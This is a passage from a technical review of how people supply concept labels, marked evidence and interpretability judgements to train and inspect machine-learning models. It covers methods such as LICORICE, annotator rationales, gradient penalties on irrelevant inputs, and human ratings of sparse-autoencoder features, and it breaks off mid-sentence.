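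Corrections can't fully repair such a model, because its second part has also learned the wrong relationship between concepts and species. Wrong corrections make its predictions worse. A model trained on clean labels tolerated a few wrong corrections, but one trained on flawed labels lost much more accuracy.

But random mistakes are the easiest kind to prevent. Koh's team took a majority vote across all the photographs of a species, which removes most isolated errors but not those that many raters share, such as confusing two similar beak shapes. Park and colleagues also tried a training method that makes networks less sensitive to small changes in their weights. It raised accuracy by about four points when 20% of labels were flipped, but by only one point when 40% were.

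Raters may also be unsure, for example when a bird's tail is out of sight or a doctor cannot tell whether an X-ray shows a lesion. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let people give a probability instead of a yes or no. In simulations, corrections became much less useful even at low levels of uncertainty, because the models had learned only from definite labels. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in those labels did harm.

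Developers also have to turn raters' statements of how sure they are into numbers. The people who labelled the bird photographs could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins and colleagues found that the number a developer assigns to each word affects the model's accuracy. They built a tool that asks raters for the probability of each possible value, and used it to relabel bird photographs.

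### The number of labels

Labelling a dataset with $m$ concepts costs about $m$ times as much as labelling it with one, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*. The full bird dataset has 11,788 photographs and 312 concepts, which makes almost 3.7 million labels. Because of this cost, researchers keep using the same few datasets. Of 123 papers the team reviewed, 72 used the bird dataset, even though its labels include errors, gaps and subjective judgements, and correcting a bird's wing colour has no clear practical benefit.

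The labeling work is a bigger problem for agents, which may pass through millions of states during training. A policy with a concept bottleneck predicts concepts from each state and then uses them to choose an action. Earlier methods assumed that a correct concept label was available for every state.

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, had the agent learn from a small number of labelled states. The method works in rounds:

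1. The agent plays with its current policy. A program keeps only a random 2–10% of the states it visits, because consecutive ones are nearly identical. It collects 4 to 10 times as many states as the rater will label.
2. Several small networks, trained on the labels so far, predict the concepts in each state.
3. The rater labels the states on which these networks disagree most.
4. The concept part of the agent trains on all the labels collected so far. The developer then freezes it and trains the part that chooses actions with ordinary reinforcement learning.
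5. The improved agent reaches new states, and the process repeats.

For a concept with a fixed set of values, the disagreement among $N$ networks is

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\tilde g_i(s) = c]$$

where $\tilde g_i(s)$ is the value that network $i$ predicts in state $s$, and the square brackets equal 1 if that value is $c$ and 0 otherwise. If three of five networks predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0, and labelling the state would probably teach the agent little.

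The team tested agents in five games. In PixelCartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in DoorKey it uses a key to open a door, and in DynamicObstacles it avoids moving balls. The other two are Atari games. The table gives rewards as a percentage of what an agent earned when it had the true concepts.

| Game | Concepts | States labelled by an earlier method | States labelled by LICORICE | Reward with correct labels | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
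|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4 | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 12 | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 8 | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 22% |
| Pong | 7 | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 13% |

Each label in the paper covers one state and includes a value for every concept. The 300 labels in DoorKey therefore contain 3,600 individual values, which is still a manageable amount for one person to label.

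Choosing the states carefully mattered most in PixelCartPole, where labelling random states gave only 34% of the reward. In the other four games, random states gave 89% to 98%, although the agent usually predicted the concepts less accurately.

The researchers read the correct labels from the games' code and memory rather than collecting them from people, although the paper describes them as human annotation. A person could easily label whether a door is open, but nobody could reliably label by eye the rate at which the paddle's acceleration changes, which is one of the concepts in Pong.

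The Pong results also show that a high reward doesn't prove that an agent has learned its concepts. With 1,000 labelled states, the agent earned 99% of the reward but got 65% of the concept values wrong. Some of these values were probably close to correct, because the test accepted only exact positions and speeds.

GPT-4o's labels were wrong 13% of the time in DynamicObstacles, 30% in DoorKey and 87% in Pong, where the agent barely learned to play. More labels didn't always help, and in DynamicObstacles the agent earned slightly less reward with 300 labels than with 200. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a developer should check a model's labels for each concept before using them.

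### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

A robot's owner may care about something that isn't on the developer's list of concepts, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The owner could demonstrate the task, but a single demonstration has many possible explanations. For example, the owner might always hold cups upright or like curved paths.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach a robot a feature separately from the task. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves the hand steadily away until the distance no longer matters. The person doesn't need to give any numbers, but must make sure that the feature's value keeps falling throughout this movement, which is called a feature trace.

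Every earlier position on the trace should have a higher feature value than every later one. A network learns the feature from these pairs the way a reward model learns from raters' choices between two responses. A typical trace had 31 positions, or 465 pairs, so ten traces give 4,650 comparisons. Training also pushes the starting points of all the traces towards one high value and the end points towards one low value. The robot then learns from a few demonstrations or corrections how much each feature matters.

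The robot can also ask for a new feature. If someone pushes its arm in a way that its existing features explain poorly, it treats the push as a sign that a feature is missing.

In a user study, 12 people taught a simulated robot arm three features: its distance from the table, from a laptop and from a person. They practised on another feature, then gave ten traces for each of the three. The features it learned from them were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network's were, and not significantly worse than those taught by experts.

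When the robot was missing only one feature, these features helped it learn the reward more accurately than a standard method that learned from an expert's demonstrations on a physical robot. When the robot had to learn every feature from the participants' traces, it had no reliable advantage over that method. The errors in several features may have added up, but the participants were also at a disadvantage because the pandemic meant they had to move a three-dimensional arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating.

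All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can identify the features they care about without help, or how they would teach something as vague as comfort.

### Asking which movements are similar

People may know what they want without being able to break it down into features. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most similar. If a person picks two that follow very different paths but both stay close to a table and away from a laptop, the robot learns that what the paths have in common matters more than their differences.

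A network represents each movement as a list of numbers, and $d$ is the squared distance between two such lists. If the person picks movements $A$ and $B$ and leaves out $C$, training minimises

$$\max\big(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\ 0\big) + \max\big(d(B,A) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the margin by which the similar pair should be closer. Suppose the margin is 1 and the distances are 4 between $A$ and $B$, 2 between $A$ and $C$, and 6 between $B$ and $C$. The first term is 3 and the second is 0. Training then moves $A$ closer to $B$ and further from $C$.

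People can answer similarity questions without judging which movement is better, so those with different preferences can contribute to the same representation. The robot can then learn each person's preferences separately.

Ten people, again mostly with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 questions about which of two movements they preferred. The representation trained on all 1,000 similarity answers predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained one. It also predicted people's preferences better, including those of a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training.

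The improvement in predicting preferences was significant but much smaller than in simulations, and the study compared the method only with an untrained network. In the more complex simulated environment, 100 similarity answers weren't enough to help, so one person would probably have to answer many more questions than the participants did.

Some participants found it hard to choose when two movements matched on one feature but differed on another. Others judged the same movements differently when the camera angle changed. The researchers had told participants which two features mattered, so the answers partly reflect those instructions.

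### Reward models and language models with concepts

A reward model for language can also have a concept bottleneck. It might score how correct and how helpful a response is, then calculate the reward from those scores. If a false answer got a high reward, a person could then see whether its correctness score was too high or correctness had too little weight in the calculation.

Training on named concepts takes many more labels than training on ordinary preferences. Rating two responses on five attributes takes ten labels, whereas choosing the better response takes one. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) requests only the concept labels expected to be most informative. Its method learned the concepts more efficiently than the baselines, without becoming worse at predicting preferences. However, broad attributes such as "helpfulness" can hide a lot of other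 information. If raters tend to prefer long responses, the helpfulness score could come to measure length.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds concepts into the language model. During training, the model learns a direction in its activations for each concept and uses these directions to make predictions. A developer can then make a concept more prominent in the text by adding its direction to the activations, or suppress the concept, without retraining the model. In an ordinary language model, a developer has to estimate such a direction after training, and the estimate depends on the method used.

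The same change in strength could have a much larger effect for one concept than for another, so the developers adjust each concept's strength to make its largest effect on any possible next token the same for all concepts. If a strength of 1 changes the most affected token's score by 0.5 and the target change is 2, they would use a strength of about 4.

The model also learns concepts that people didn't label. These should make it more flexible, but Mahinpei's experiment with the spare unit is a reason to check whether each labelled concept still represents only what its name describes.

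Developers can get a similar structure without changing the language model. Skirzyński and colleagues describe systems in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. The questions might be "Does the action spend money?" and "Can anyone undo it?" A person can correct an answer or change the rule.

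Small errors can add up in such a system. In one of the team's tests, a model checks completed Sudoku grids against 27 rules, and a grid is valid only if it satisfies all of them. If the model judges each rule correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will reject 24% of valid grids ($1 - 0.99^{27}$).

A person can help by checking only the most informative concepts in uncertain cases. The team measures the benefit as the share of cases the model can decide, minus the average share of concepts a person has to check. If the model decides 90% of grids and people check an average of 3 of the 27 rules per grid, it saves about 79% of the work. This measure treats every check as equally quick, so a developer would need to adjust it for concepts that take an expert longer to judge.

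## Having people mark the evidence a model should use

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts before training starts. Marking evidence takes less preparation, because a rater only has to point to the evidence, such as the words "7 less than" in the fraction problem. These marks can help a model learn faster, and they can also stop it from relying on something irrelevant. Early research, mostly on sorting documents, focused on faster learning.

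### Labelling words instead of documents

Suppose someone wants a program to find news stories about Hurricane Mitch. They could read stories and label each one, or they could tell the program that the word "Mitch" matters. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, timed eight people doing both. On average, they took 2.8 seconds to judge a word or short phrase and 14.3 seconds to judge a document.

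People were fairly good at picking out informative words. For each topic, the researchers used the full labelled collection to find the 20 most informative words, then mixed them with less useful ones. People found 65% of the 20, while a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found 38%. People also agreed with each other reasonably well, with an average kappa of 0.68. One participant kept confusing stories about company earnings with stories about acquisitions, but still found 14 of the 20 most informative words for earnings.

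The team then simulated a program that asked for feedback on ten words after each new document and gave the marked words ten times as much weight. The table shows the resulting classifiers' scores, calculated as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of their picks that were right) and recall (the share of relevant documents they found). The times are estimated from the measured speeds.

| Topic | 7 documents (1.7 min) | 7 documents plus words (4 min) | 22 documents (5.2 min) |
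|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Judging words helped a lot for the same number of documents, but judging ten words takes twice as long as judging one document. On four of the five topics, a person would have got a better classifier by labelling only documents and spending another minute or so. Hurricane Mitch is the exception, probably because few stories are about it and one name identifies many of them.

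Word labels save more time when the program can learn from them without any labelled documents. *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) had people assign words to classes, then pushed a classifier to predict the matching class for unlabelled documents containing those words. In one of the most favourable tests, which involved telling messages about IBM computers from messages about Macs, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. Across three people and three tasks, labelling words was 3.7 times faster per label but raised final accuracy by only about 1% on average.

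*Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) applied the idea to splitting text into fields, such as the rent and contact details in a flat advertisement. People took about 4 seconds to label a word, 2 seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label each token (roughly a word) in a full text. In one session, labelling ten words or patterns (about 40 seconds' work) raised accuracy from 46.5% to 60.5%, and labelling nine more raised it to 67.1%. The table compares the best methods after ten simulated minutes.

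| Task | Labelling full texts | Labelling words |
|---|---|---|
| Flat advertisements | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Academic references | 83.2% | 88.2% |

Software supplied the labels in that comparison, but three real users also got better results from labelling words.

The option to skip a word matters because labels for uninformative words can make a model less accurate. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) found that 90 extra word labels improved accuracy much more than 100 document labels on three of four collections. On the fourth, a set of Reuters news stories, the extra word labels reduced accuracy. The simulated rater had to label 100 words even when few were informative, so it linked "south" with company acquisitions and "proven" with gold, though a person would probably have skipped both words.

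### Highlighting the reason for a label

A rationale is a passage that a rater highlights to justify one label, unlike a word label, which applies to every document. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected rationales for film reviews by having raters highlight the phrases that would most encourage someone to see the film, or most discourage them.

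For each highlighted phrase, the team made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy. If $x$ represents a positive review, $v$ the copy and $w$ the classifier's weights, training aims for

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \geq \mu$$

Deleting "the romance was enchanting", for example, should lower the review's score by at least $\mu$. The classifier can violate this rule with a penalty, so a badly chosen highlight doesn't have to ruin the training.

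Raters already have to read a review to label it, which limits the extra work of highlighting. Four people took 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long to label and highlight as to label alone. The next table measures time in units of one plain label, on the assumption that a label with highlighting takes two.

| Reviews labelled | Reviews with rationales | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 800 | 86.9% |
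| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

Highlighting half of the 800 reviews gave slightly higher accuracy than labelling another 800, and took three quarters of the time. For the slowest rater, highlighting would have taken longer than labelling the extra reviews. Rationales are therefore most useful when a developer has no more documents to label, or when labelling more would no longer help much.

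One of the paper's authors supplied all the rationales used in training. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, later reported significant improvements with each annotator's rationales, so the benefit doesn't depend on one unusually careful person. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that software-generated rationales helped just as much as human ones, so the benefit may not depend on people at all. A developer with a similar task should try generated rationales before paying people to highlight evidence.

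### Penalising reliance on the wrong evidence

Marks can also correct a model that has learned a shortcut. One model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. These patients were at greater risk, but the hospitals had given them better care. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses this case to motivate a training method in which people mark the inputs that should not affect the prediction.

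For one example with inputs $x_d$, correct class labels $y_k$ and predicted probabilities $\hat y_k$, training minimises

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_k y_k \log \hat y_k}_{\text{right answer}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_d \Big(A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log \hat y_k\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $A_d$ is 1 if a person marked input $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when that input changes slightly. The last term keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

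Suppose a model recognises horses from two inputs. The first measures how horse-like the shape is, and the second is 1 if the photograph carries a source tag. In the training photographs, only horses have the tag. The model computes the probability of a horse as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

A person marks the tag as irrelevant, so $A_1 = 0$ and $A_2 = 1$. With two classes, the derivative for the tag works out as $w_2(1-2p)$. For a photograph of a horse with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, three possible models compare as follows, with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and the last term left out:

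| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $p$ | Loss for the answer | Derivative for the tag | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.127 | −1.14 | 0.131 | 0.257 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.127 | −0.38 | 0.015 | 0.141 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 |

All three models assign the right answer the same probability, so training on answers alone gives no reason to prefer one. The penalty favours the model that doesn't use the tag.

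Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to irrelevant inputs rather than reward sensitivity to relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how sensitive a model should be to relevant inputs. If a model already predicts an answer with high confidence, a small change even in the right evidence may hardly affect its output.

Developers can't choose $\lambda_1$ in the usual way, by checking accuracy on held-out examples, because those examples normally contain the same shortcut. The paper recommends raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. A value ten times too large or too small does little harm, but a far larger one makes the model no better than guessing.

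The team tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on ordinary digits.

Raters may not need to mark many examples. In a simpler task with coloured pixels, marking 50 images (0.2% of the data) was enough to change the rule the network learned, as long as every training batch included some of them.

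When nobody can say in advance which inputs are irrelevant, a developer can train a series of models, each penalised for using the inputs that earlier ones relied on most. An expert then chooses the model that relies on the most sensible evidence. On the digits with grey squares, the second model in the series avoided the shortcut without anyone marking the inputs.

### Correcting a model's explanations

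People often notice a shortcut only when they see what a model is using. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, therefore propose a loop in which the expert responds to the model's explanations:

1. The model picks an example, predicts its label and highlights the parts of the input that influenced the prediction.
2. If the label is wrong, the expert corrects it.
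3. If the label is right but the highlighted evidence is irrelevant, the expert marks that evidence.
4. The program turns the marks into a penalty like the one above, or into new training examples in which the irrelevant part varies but the label stays the same.
5. The model trains again, and the loop repeats.

The new examples work with any kind of model, including those whose derivatives can't be computed. On pictures of clothing with misleading corner patches, adding one example per training image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Three per image raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the penalty. In this test, the expert was simulated by a program that made no mistakes.

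The team's main case was a disease of sugar beet. They used a camera that records many wavelengths of light to photograph discs of healthy and infected leaf on a nutrient gel. A network classified the discs with 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high. Explanations of its decisions showed that it identified infected samples largely from the gel around the leaf. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the team used this rule to mark everything outside the leaf in every image, so the biologist didn't have to make thousands of individual marks.

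After retraining, the explanations highlighted only leaf tissue, often the diseased spots, and accuracy fell to 95%. The team checked whether the network had stopped using the gel by replacing the background in the test images with a uniform average colour, calculated in two ways.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
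| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction failed with ordinary colour photographs. The network trained on them kept using the background to some extent whatever settings the team tried, probably because three colours carry too little information about the disease. Having people mark the right evidence doesn't help much if that evidence isn't clear enough to give the answer.

### Marking what matters to an agent

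Agents can learn more from a "good" or "bad" rating when the rater also shows what it was based on. For example, a driving agent told that braking was right could learn faster if someone also pointed to the stop sign. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a method called EXPAND. A rater watches a recording of the agent's recent play, judges its actions and marks the objects that mattered. The program then makes five copies of each judged image, blurring everything outside the marked areas by a different amount in each copy.

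The agent learns from the verdict on the original and on every copy. Training also penalises the agent for valuing an action $a$ differently in the original image $s$ and in a blurred copy $s_i$. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value that it gives to the action, the penalty is

$$\operatorname{average}_{i,a}\ \big|\,Q(s,a) - Q(s_i,a)\,\big|$$

where the average covers every copy and every possible action. If blurring the scenery changes how good the agent thinks braking is, this term goes up.

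In simulations, EXPAND learned to play a taxi game and Pong almost perfectly with 35% less experience than methods that used only good-or-bad verdicts. In a car-racing game, it needed 80,000 steps instead of 120,000 to reach the same score. Because the agent asked for feedback at fixed intervals, the amount of feedback fell by the same proportion. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an exploration game, the marks gave no advantage over verdicts alone. Blurring whole images or cropping them at random didn't help in any of the games, so the benefit came from knowing which areas mattered.

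These raters were programs. Trained agents supplied the verdicts, and hand-written rules marked the objects. Three graduate students then trained agents on the racing game for up to 30 minutes. They gave an average of 2,026 verdicts with marks, compared with 2,405 plain verdicts in the same time, and the agents trained with marks did significantly better. Marking was quick because software had already outlined the cars and lanes, so the students mostly had to deselect what was irrelevant. Marking would take longer without such software.

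Guan and colleagues also tried training an agent to make its map of important areas match the marks. That agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. The researchers suspect that matching the marks conflicted with earning reward. They took the weight of the matching term from earlier work on classifiers, so a different weight might have worked better.

### When the explanation improves but the shortcut remains

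A model can avoid a penalty on its explanations and still use the forbidden evidence. Ross and colleagues' loss penalizes a derivative, which measures only the effect of small changes to the input. In the digit images, the grey square had ten possible shades in training, one for each digit. A network's output could stay constant around each shade and jump between one shade and the next. The derivative with respect to the square would then be zero at every training image, so there would be no penalty, yet the network could still identify the digit from the shade. The high test accuracy shows that this didn't happen, but a larger network might learn such a solution.

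In the sugar beet experiment, the corrected network's explanations highlighted only leaf tissue, but replacing the background still cut its accuracy from 95% to 87% or 82%. The network may still have been using the gel, or the artificial backgrounds may have confused it. Either way, the explanations alone would have made it look more reliable than it was, so a developer also needs to change the evidence the model should ignore and check whether the output changes.

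Explanations can also miss a shortcut that a person is supposed to correct. Ross and colleagues combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, so that a network could use either to predict the class. Removing the flower measurements cut the network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, so it had relied on them. But LIME, a common tool for explaining predictions, identified only one important input, a tumour measurement, so an expert who thought the flower measurements were irrelevant would have seen nothing to correct.

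### Do people mark what the model needs?

Marking evidence is easier than predicting what influenced a model, because a rater only needs to know the subject. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people did barely better than chance at predicting what influenced a model. But people's marks are incomplete. When Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on the highlighted phrases alone, it did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed. The highlights were useful hints about where to look, but the rest of the text contained patterns that nobody had marked.

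Raters also differ in how much they mark. One of the two paid students highlighted about five phrases per review and the other about ten. The second student's highlights overlapped 70% of the first's, but the first's overlapped only 42% of the second's. A method that treats unmarked text as irrelevant, as EXPAND does with unmarked parts of an image, would therefore produce different models from the two students' highlights. It is safer to ask raters to mark what is definitely irrelevant, as the biologist did, and let training determine how much the rest matters.

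The same passage can support opposite conclusions. Two of the paper's authors sometimes highlighted the same words, one as evidence that a review was positive and the other as evidence that it was negative. One such sentence began "Even with its numerous flaws" and went on to say the film comes together. A highlight shows where the evidence is but not how to interpret it, so a model can use the right words and still interpret them wrongly. In the fraction problem, a solver could attend to "7 less than" and still write "3x + 7".

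## Whether people can judge features a model has learned by itself

People who label concepts or mark evidence start from what they know about the subject. With a feature that a network has learned by itself, they first have to work out what it responds to. It is easy to mix up three questions about such a feature:

| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Is the feature readable? | People look at inputs that activate it and say whether they see a pattern |
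| Is the description correct? | People use the description to predict what the feature does on new inputs |
| Is the feature worth acting on? | Someone changes or removes it and measures whether the model does its job better |

People may find a feature easy to interpret but still describe it wrongly, because the obvious pattern may hold for only some of the inputs that activate it. A correct description may also be useless if the feature has little effect on the model's output.

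### Splitting activations into features

A neuron, which is a single unit in a network, often responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron that activates at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly on words containing capital letters or numbers. They couldn't work out what it contributed to the model's decision.

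One explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, by giving each property its own direction in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version. For an activation pattern $x$, the autoencoder computes

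$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ from the active features. Training minimises

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

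The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activity values smaller.

Suppose the activation pattern is just two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda = 0.1$, two ways of rebuilding the pattern compare as follows:

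| Features used | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.5 |

Both rebuild the pattern perfectly, but training prefers to use one feature.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using about 2 billion tokens of text. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of features 64 times as large as the number of values in the activations it was trained on. The features still missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, so a person who reads every feature won't see everything the model computes.

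### Putting a feature in front of a person

The full procedure has five steps, although many studies leave some out:

1. A program runs the model on a large collection of text and records how active the feature is on each token.
2. The rater sees the passages that activate it most, with the relevant words highlighted.
3. The rater also sees which output tokens become more or less likely when someone sets the feature to zero.
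4. The rater writes a short description and may score how clear the pattern is.
5. The rater sees new passages without highlights and uses the description to predict which of them activate the feature.

Marks and colleagues used the first four steps, with scores from 0 to 100. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out the effect on outputs but included the prediction test. Its annotators read 15 passages that activated a feature, described the pattern in at most 30 words, and then made predictions for 15 new passages.

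One feature in the paper activates on words such as "round", "circular" and "cylindrical". A language model described it as responding to words for round shapes. The new passages included a watch with a "circular polished silver bezel" and the "eleventh round" of a racing series. The racing passage is a useful test because a person has to decide whether the feature responds to the shape or just to the word "round". Of the original 15 passages, every one that contains "round" seems to fit both interpretations.

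### How readable people find them

Marks and colleagues had people rate neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Some were chosen at random, and others were the 30 with the most influence on a particular task. The two tasks were choosing a verb that agreed with its subject and telling professors from nurses by their biographies.

| How the researchers chose them | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
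|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most influence on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most influence on the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The features were clearly more readable than the neurons in all three comparisons. The score of 81.5 may be partly due to the task being easy, since many features in the profession classifier detect names or pronouns such as "she".

The raters, described in the paper as crowdworkers, were machine-learning researchers recruited from a Slack channel for people interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this affected the results and expect ordinary raters to vary more. Even these raters often mistakenly described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", when it responded to grammar, such as plural nouns, so a confident rating can come with a wrong description.

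Two studies from Google DeepMind compared autoencoder designs without telling raters which design a feature came from. The penalty in the standard design makes active features look weaker than they are. For example, if the true activity is 1 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is lowest at an activity of 0.5. A gated autoencoder avoids this by detecting whether a feature is active separately from estimating how active it is, and penalising only the detection.

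For the gated design, five raters judged 150 features from one language model and seven judged 192 from another. They looked mainly at each feature's strongest examples and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether they could explain it. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated features averaged 0.13 higher than standard ones (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that gated features were at least comparable to standard ones. Each feature had a single rater, so the study didn't measure whether two people would give the same answer.

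The other study, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), introduced JumpReLU, an autoencoder design that sets any activity below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active features instead of their total activity. Five raters gave 405 ratings, this time after seeing examples from the full range of activity, and found JumpReLU features about as readable as those from two other designs. The paper warns that it is unclear how well human or automatic ratings of this kind predict whether an autoencoder is useful.

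### Predicting which images activate a unit

The largest human study of readability, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested how well more than 1,900 online workers could interpret 767 units from nine image classifiers. The units came from the original networks, not from sparse autoencoders.

Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new images and picked the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The task tested whether participants understood the unit without requiring them to put the pattern into words.

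In the easiest version, the new images were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection, and people answered correctly about 80% of the time. They did worse when the examples were images that a program had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by choosing the new images from the 99th percentile of activity instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with artificial examples it fell close to chance. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile. A unit that was easy to interpret in the first version wasn't necessarily easy in the harder ones.

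The researchers checked whether weaker activity might reflect a different behaviour that the examples never showed. They found that activity tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of very strong responses. The result is therefore a serious problem for anyone who describes a unit from its strongest examples, because the network also uses the unit on ordinary images.

Neither larger models nor more accurate classifiers were easier to interpret. The nine networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. They are all tiny compared with today's largest models, so the study can't show whether the same is true of those, but it gives no reason to expect interpretability to improve by itself.

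### Are the descriptions correct?

Recent studies of language models mostly use software to write and test descriptions of features, and a few people to check the software. Jin and colleagues recruited three annotators at a university to describe 30 features and make 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time.

The paper doesn't correct this figure for chance, but even if people and the model each marked only a tenth of the passages as activating, kappa would be about 0.85. They agreed less about which features were easier to predict. The correlation between people's scores and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators.

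These annotators weren't machine learning specialists, which is encouraging. But the study shows that people and GPT-5-mini make similar predictions, and both could be making the same mistakes.

The prediction test can also miss gaps in a feature. Researchers use the term absorption for cases where a general feature stops responding to inputs that a more specific feature covers. In the example with the pattern (3, 4), suppose that (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0.6, 0.8) for the word "short". Training favors representing "short" with the specific feature alone, so the "starts with S" feature doesn't respond to it. A person who has seen the general feature respond to many other words that start with S would have no reason to suspect an exception.

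Jin and colleagues designed a training method to reduce absorption. In a comparison over five training runs, it lowered the absorption rate from 19% to 7%, but the score on the automatic version of the prediction test stayed at 93%. The test evidently can't be relied on to reveal the gaps that absorption causes, although few of the randomly sampled features it used may have had such gaps.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, test the limits of a description more directly. Given a description, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some near misses that shouldn't. If $A$ is the share of the first group that activate it and $B$ is the share of near misses that don't, the score is

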